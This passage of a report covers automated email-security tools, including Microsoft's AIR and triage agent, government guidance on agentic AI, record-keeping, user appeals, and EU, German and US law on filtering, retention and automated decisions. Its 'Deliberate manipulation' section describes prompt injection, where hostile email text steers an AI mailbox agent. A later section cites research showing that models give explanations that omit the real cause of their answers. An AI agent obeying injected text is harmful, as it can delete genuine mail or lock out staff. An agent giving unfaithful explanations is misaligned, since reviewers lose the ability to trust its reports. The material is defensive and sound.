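The guidance accepts that automation can match the speed of automated attacks, but warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat normal behaviour as an incident and disrupt services. It advises organisations to get accurate alerts from a SIEM first. It says SOAR platforms are usually unsuitable for "immature environments", such as those without an experienced security team. Security staff should choose what to automate, with help from engineers, developers and legal or risk specialists. The Australian Signals Directorate's version for executives adds that automated actions must not hinder human responders.

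This advice is harder for a small company to follow. Without a security team, it has nobody to tune an automated tool, but also nobody to approve a removal at 2 a.m. It could automate only short holds and forced sign-ins, and pay an outside provider to review them. According to the guidance, outsiders may know less about the organisation, so the provider would need a contact there who can confirm whether an invoice is genuine.

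More recent guidance covers agentic AI, systems that plan and take actions with little human intervention. In its notice of 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to introduce these systems gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the accompanying joint guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions. In its advice of 24 July on using agents for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends starting with lower-risk uses before widening an agent's autonomy and privileges.

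The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian government standard, focuses more on responding to failures. It calls for kill switches, which halt a system quickly, and for a way to return to the last known safe state. These measures come closest to the automatic stop and bulk undo described above.

All this guidance supports gradual automation with human control over the most serious actions. Organisations still have to decide which email actions are serious. Permanently deleting an email or suspending a clinician's account clearly is, but holding a suspected phishing email for half an hour probably isn't. Requiring approval for that hold could leave people exposed to phishing in order to avoid a very small risk.

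### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers may try to get a tool to classify a malicious message as harmless, or cause it to remove genuine mail and lock out staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that hostile text in an email can influence an AI agent that monitors a mailbox. An attacker gains more by misleading an agent that can do more on its own.

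The main safeguard is to keep permission decisions outside the AI model. The model can read a message and propose an action, but separate software with fixed rules should check that action against the caps and the approval table before anything happens. Nothing written in an email should be able to change those rules. The model should also have only the access its task requires, so an agent that sorts reported messages shouldn't be able to suspend accounts.

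Serious actions should depend on evidence that an outsider can't easily supply. The content of an email, or a burst of reports about it, may justify a short hold, but suspending an account should also require evidence from sign-in records or another separate source. Caps also limit how much disruption a successful deception can cause.

Security staff should look for patterns across removals, such as repeated action against one supplier or one team. They should keep the exact limits out of public documents and restrict who can change them. Any change to a cap or an exclusion should require a second person's approval and trigger an alert to someone who didn't make the change.

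## Keeping records, telling users and meeting legal duties

Security staff need a record of each removal to notice that a tool keeps removing one supplier's mail. The record also lets someone who wasn't involved work out why a message disappeared and restore it, even if the analyst has since left and the vendor has updated the tool.

### What a record has to hold

The table shows a record for one of the paper supplier's six genuine reminders, in an organisation that lets AIR delete similarity clusters without approval. The details are invented.

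| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | "Overdue invoice", from the supplier to a buyer; message ID and recipient address; fingerprint taken on arrival; full copy in a restricted archive |
| Evidence | Same subject and sender domain as 25 messages judged high confidence phishing; no malicious link or file in this message |
| Verdict and confidence | Malicious, because of the cluster; no confidence given for this message |
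| Model and rule version | Model version not disclosed by the vendor; cluster rule "subject and sender domain"; copy of the settings on 1 October |
| Policy applied | Soft-delete similarity clusters without approval; an administrator turned this on on 12 January |
| Actor | Automation; no approver |
| Time (UTC) | Delivered 29 September, 09:12; verdict 1 October, 13:58; deleted 14:02 |
| Scope | 21 messages; list of message IDs and mailboxes attached |
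| Notice | None; the supplier phoned on 6 October |
| Reversal | An analyst restored all six reminders on 6 October at 15:20, after accounts confirmed the debt; this one had been in the buyer's "To pay" folder; payment went out five days late |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the message. Changing even one character changes the code, so a fingerprint can show that a copy is unaltered. The organisation also needs the copy itself, because nobody can rebuild the message from the fingerprint. The tool should take the fingerprint before it rewrites any links, or the code will match only the altered version.

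The evidence field should hold the content the tool examined at the time, such as a screenshot of the linked page. The attacker's page changed within hours of delivery, so an investigator who opens the link a month later may find that it has changed again.

The record should also state which combination of features defined a cluster. Appel lists four combinations that can define a similarity cluster in Defender, and a reviewer who doesn't know which one was used can't tell why the reminders were included. The record should list the messages too, because the same search may return a different set after people have moved or deleted some of them.

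A customer often can't find out which version of a vendor's model produced a verdict, but it can at least record the time and its own settings. If the tool learns from corrections, as Microsoft's triage agent does, the record should also include the lessons stored at that moment. Microsoft keeps all analyst feedback for audit, including corrections that analysts chose not to teach the agent.

### How Microsoft's logs mark automated actions

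Defender labels an automatic AIR removal differently in each place where an administrator might look for it, according to Microsoft.

| Where | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Action center, History tab | Decided by | Automation |
| The investigation's pending action history | Handled by | Automation |
| Threat Explorer | Additional action | Automated remediation:automated |
| Advanced hunting, EmailPostDeliveryEvents table | ActionType and ActionTrigger | Automated Remediation and Automation |

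A search of the events table needs both values. According to Microsoft, the ActionTrigger field groups removals an administrator started with those the administrator only approved, and has other values for mechanisms such as ZAP. The field therefore separates automatic actions from human ones, but doesn't show whether an analyst or the tool proposed a removal.

Older logs are less reliable for distinguishing manual from automated actions. According to a 2024 roadmap entry copied by Handsontek, Defender was then recording every AIR action that a security team approved as a manual remediation. Microsoft planned to relabel these as approved automated actions from September 2024, so a fall in manual removals after the change may come only from the new label.

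One email can also have several rows. In the notice *MC1150118*, Microsoft explains that Sentinel's email table adds a row when a message's verdict or location changes, and suggests a query that keeps only the latest row for each message and recipient. That query suits a dashboard, but an investigator needs every row, because the latest may show a harmless message in the inbox and omit the days it was missing.

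The log may also include attempted removals that failed. One of Microsoft's sample queries finds phishing messages that ZAP tried to remove but could not, which the log marks with the result "Error". An analyst who counts these as removals will think the messages are gone when people can still open them.

The account name in the log also matters, because if the agent runs under an analyst's account, a later reader could mistake its verdicts for the analyst's. Microsoft lets customers run the triage agent under a new, dedicated identity or an existing user account, and recommends the new identity. Advanced hunting normally covers only the last 30 days, so an organisation must export the data if it wants to examine older decisions.

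### What a written explanation can prove

Microsoft's triage agent provides a written explanation for each verdict, a diagram of its workflow and a view of the steps it took. Microsoft presents these steps as the logic behind the classification. The steps can help a reviewer, but the explanation doesn't prove what caused the verdict.

A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it does a stated confidence, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the pattern.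 Those models are long out of date, and a current one may do better, but a buyer can't assume so without a test.

Suppose the agent's explanation for flagging an invoice cites urgent wording. A tester can rewrite the invoice in a calm tone and submit it ten times. If the agent still classifies it as malicious every time, the urgent wording wasn't necessary for the verdict. If the verdict changes when the tester replaces the sender's domain, the domain probably mattered more. The test shows how the tool behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved when it removed the email.

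The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that a link led to a fake sign-in page, a reviewer can check the saved screenshot. A log entry made by the software as it opened the link is stronger evidence than the agent's later description, although the entry doesn't show how much the page influenced the verdict. The record should therefore keep the explanation in a separate field from the evidence.

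### Telling the user and handling an appeal

The buyer in the sample record learned about the missing invoice only because the supplier phoned. A notice on 1 October could have saved five days. Such a notice needs to include the sender, the subject, the time, a brief reason, a way to ask for release and the date when the recoverable copy expires. It shouldn't include links from the message. Attackers imitate quarantine notices, so it is safer to tell staff to open the quarantine page from a bookmark than to put a button in the email. A daily summary is enough for spam, but a removal from someone's inbox should have its own notice because the person may already be working from the message.

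Telling the sender is riskier. An automatic reply shows an attacker which version of an email the filter caught, and spammers often forge the sender's address, so the reply may go to a stranger. If the filter flags a message while it is still arriving, it can reject it, and the sender's mail server will normally report the failure. After delivery, staff can contact the sender once they know the message is genuine.

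Recipients often know whether they were expecting an invoice, but they may also be the people the attacker has fooled. It makes sense to let them release ordinary spam themselves but require them to request the release of suspected phishing. Someone other than the analyst who approved the removal should review the request and record the reason if they refuse it.

The normal procedure can go wrong when an attacker controls the account. A warning that the security team is about to revoke its sessions would give the attacker time to add a forwarding rule or register another phone. The attacker could also delete the notice before the real user sees it, or appeal in the user's name. The tool should therefore cut off access first. A person can then call the user on a number the organisation held before the incident, since the attacker may have changed the one in the directory. The same applies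 to a shared mailbox if anyone with access to it may be compromised. Staff should set a deadline for reaching the user, because the delay could otherwise leave an innocent person locked out without an explanation.

### Who may read the records

A good record of a removed email can contain private information, such as an employee's medical appointment or a complaint about a manager. The triage agent needs permission to read email content, and Microsoft tells customers to give the people who monitor it at least the same permissions. Everyone who supervises the agent can therefore also read employees' email, which is a reason to keep the group small.

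An organisation can put the message ID, fingerprint, verdict and times in the general log and keep the full message in a restricted archive. Anyone who opens an archived message should have to give a reason, and the system should log the access. If the agent's explanation quotes the message, it should go in the archive too, because otherwise private text would appear on an incident page that more people can open.

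Replacing names with codes reduces the harm if the log leaks, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, still applies because the organisation can work out who is who. The GDPR would probably still apply to the organisation's log under a change that EU governments proposed in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, the same coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds it but not for an outside recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

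The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. They can delete the full copy of a wrongly removed newsletter once the appeal period ends, but a basic record of the removal may be worth keeping for a year to measure the tool's errors.

### May an organisation inspect, withhold or delete mail?

In the EU, scanning mail for attacks has a fairly firm legal basis because Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. That basis doesn't cover using the same scans to judge how staff behave. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of privacy after an employer read an employee's private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring.

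Withholding mail can be a crime under German law. Section 206 of the German Criminal Code protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications. Among other things, it prohibits the owners and staff of businesses that provide such services from suppressing, without authorisation, a message entrusted to the business for transmission. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

The Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe applied the section to email on 10 January 2005, in what Schmid (2008), in *CyLaw-Report IV*, describes as apparently the first decision on email filtering. A university had blocked a former researcher's mail without telling him or the people he was writing to. The court held that this could be an offence and that prosecutors had to investigate, but it did not convict anyone. It accepted that blocking might be justified in some cases, such as when a message carries a virus that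 could damage the system. *Heimliches Spam-Filtern kann illegal sein* (2005), an article in the computer magazine c't, warned that the reasoning also applied to companies that run their own mail systems if they suppress messages without the recipients' knowledge and consent.

The law is unsettled on how far this applies to an ordinary employer. The Karlsruhe court treated the university as a telecommunications business because people used its mail system for more than official work. In 2011 the Regional Labour Court of Berlin-Brandenburg took the opposite view of an employer that allowed private email at work, but a criminal court doesn't have to follow that ruling. It is also unclear whether this applies to removal after delivery, because a message that has reached the mailbox may no longer be in transmission. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that telecommunications secrecy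 still protects mail stored on a provider's server, but it was deciding a constitutional question about a police seizure, not interpreting section 206.

An honest filtering mistake carries less legal risk than the university's decision to block one man, because section 206 covers only intentional acts. Someone who chooses to delete messages permanently and without notice, knowing that the filter often catches genuine mail, has a weaker defence. An employer in Germany can lower the risk by telling staff how the filter works, getting their agreement if they may use the account privately, and quarantining messages where recipients can see them listed. Refusing a message before the server has accepted it also makes it harder to argue that the message was entrusted to the company.

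### Must it keep a malicious message?

Microsoft tells customers who turn on AIR's automatic deletion to check their legal duties to retain email, including messages marked as malicious. In the United States, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens in federal civil cases when a party loses electronic evidence. It applies if all of the following are true:

- The party should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or expected.
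- The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore or replace it by other means.

If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party that lost it, require proof that this party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

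Most phishing emails never lead to a lawsuit, so the rule gives no reason to keep them all. But once the accounts department has paid a fake invoice, the company may end up in a dispute with its bank, its insurer or the supplier whose mailbox the attacker used, and the email would be central evidence. Staff then need to stop any automatic deletion that could remove it and place the affected mailboxes on hold. The committee that drafted the current rule noted that a court can take the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system into account, but that a party that expects litigation may have to intervene in that routine. A fingerprint wouldn't replace the lost email, although another recipient's copy might.

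Some industries must keep mail even when nobody expects a lawsuit. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, must keep the business-related communications they receive for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule clearly covers a client's order that a tool deletes by mistake, but Exchange Online keeps a soft-deleted message for only 14 to 30 days. The firm therefore needs an archive that copies mail on arrival, before any tool can remove it.

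A mass phishing email probably doesn't relate to the firm's business, but a false payment instruction sent from a client's real account might. The wording of the rule doesn't settle this. If the firm archives everything, it doesn't have to rely on the tool's verdict to decide what the law requires, but it has a larger store of private mail to protect.

### Is a suspension an automated decision under the GDPR?

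Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

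A tool that suspends an account before anyone has looked at the case makes that decision without human involvement, even if someone reviews it an hour later. Requiring an analyst's approval first might not take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR either, if the analyst approves whatever the tool proposes. It is harder to say whether a suspension affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

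The strongest precedent for applying Article 22 to automated account suspensions is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court found that Article 22 covered several of these decisions because Uber had not shown that its staff played a meaningful part in them. A freelancer who can't take work without a company account is in a similar position to those drivers, unlike a salaried clerk who loses a morning's email but keeps her job and pay. The factors listed in the EU data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 include how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important. By those criteria, a forced sign-in is almost certainly too minor, and a short suspension that a person quickly reviews probably is too. A suspension that lasts for days or costs someone their pay may well qualify.

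An employer could also argue that a suspension is necessary to perform the employment contract safely, but this argument is weakened because a person could often have made the decision instead. Recital 71 mentions automated decisions that protect the security and reliability of a service, but only where a law expressly authorises them.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU widened the meaning of "decision". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when considering loans. It argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Similarly, in the lockouts of April 2025, Microsoft raised users' risk levels and customers' own rules then blocked the accounts. The comparison is limited because SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own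 behalf, while a security vendor usually processes data on its customer's behalf. The court has apparently not ruled on the suspension of a work account.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this moved away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The campaign group EDRi made the same criticism, and reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text among the member states had dropped the change.

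The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law lists the main GDPR amendments without mentioning Article 22, which is consistent with EDRi's report but doesn't confirm it. None of this was law by late October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* noted that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position. An employer planning automatic suspensions must therefore work with the existing Article 22. Offering every suspended user a prompt call from someone who can restore the account takes little effort and would provide most of the article's safeguards if a court later decided that it applied.

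### Does the EU AI Act treat these tools as high-risk?

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The closest to email security is the use of AI as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, roads, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A tool that only removes phishing emails and protects accounts is therefore probably not high-risk, even at a power company.

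The word "solely" is open to interpretation, and a recital guides how a law is read but is not itself binding. Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour or performance, or to make decisions affecting the terms of their employment. If a product scores staff on how often they click on suspicious links and managers use the scores in appraisals, it could be high-risk under that heading, whatever the vendor calls it. A tool that locks an account for an hour to stop an attacker is much less likely to fall into that category.

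Organisations have some time to resolve the doubtful cases because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, a report on the political agreement of May 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. At the time of the agreement, the official guidelines on how to classify systems had not yet been published.
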